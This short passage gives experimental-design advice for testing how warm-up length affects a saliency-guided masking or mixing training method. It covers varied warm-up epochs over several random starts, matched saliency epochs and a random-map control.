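The most direct test of warm-up length is to train the full method with warm-ups of 0, 30 and 60 epochs, using several random starts for each. If every run has the same total length, a longer warm-up leaves fewer saliency epochs, so a second comparison should keep the number of saliency epochs equal. A control that replaces the maps with random ones also helps. If the control is just as accurate, the benefit comes from the masking or mixing itself, and the warm-up length hardly matters for accuracy.
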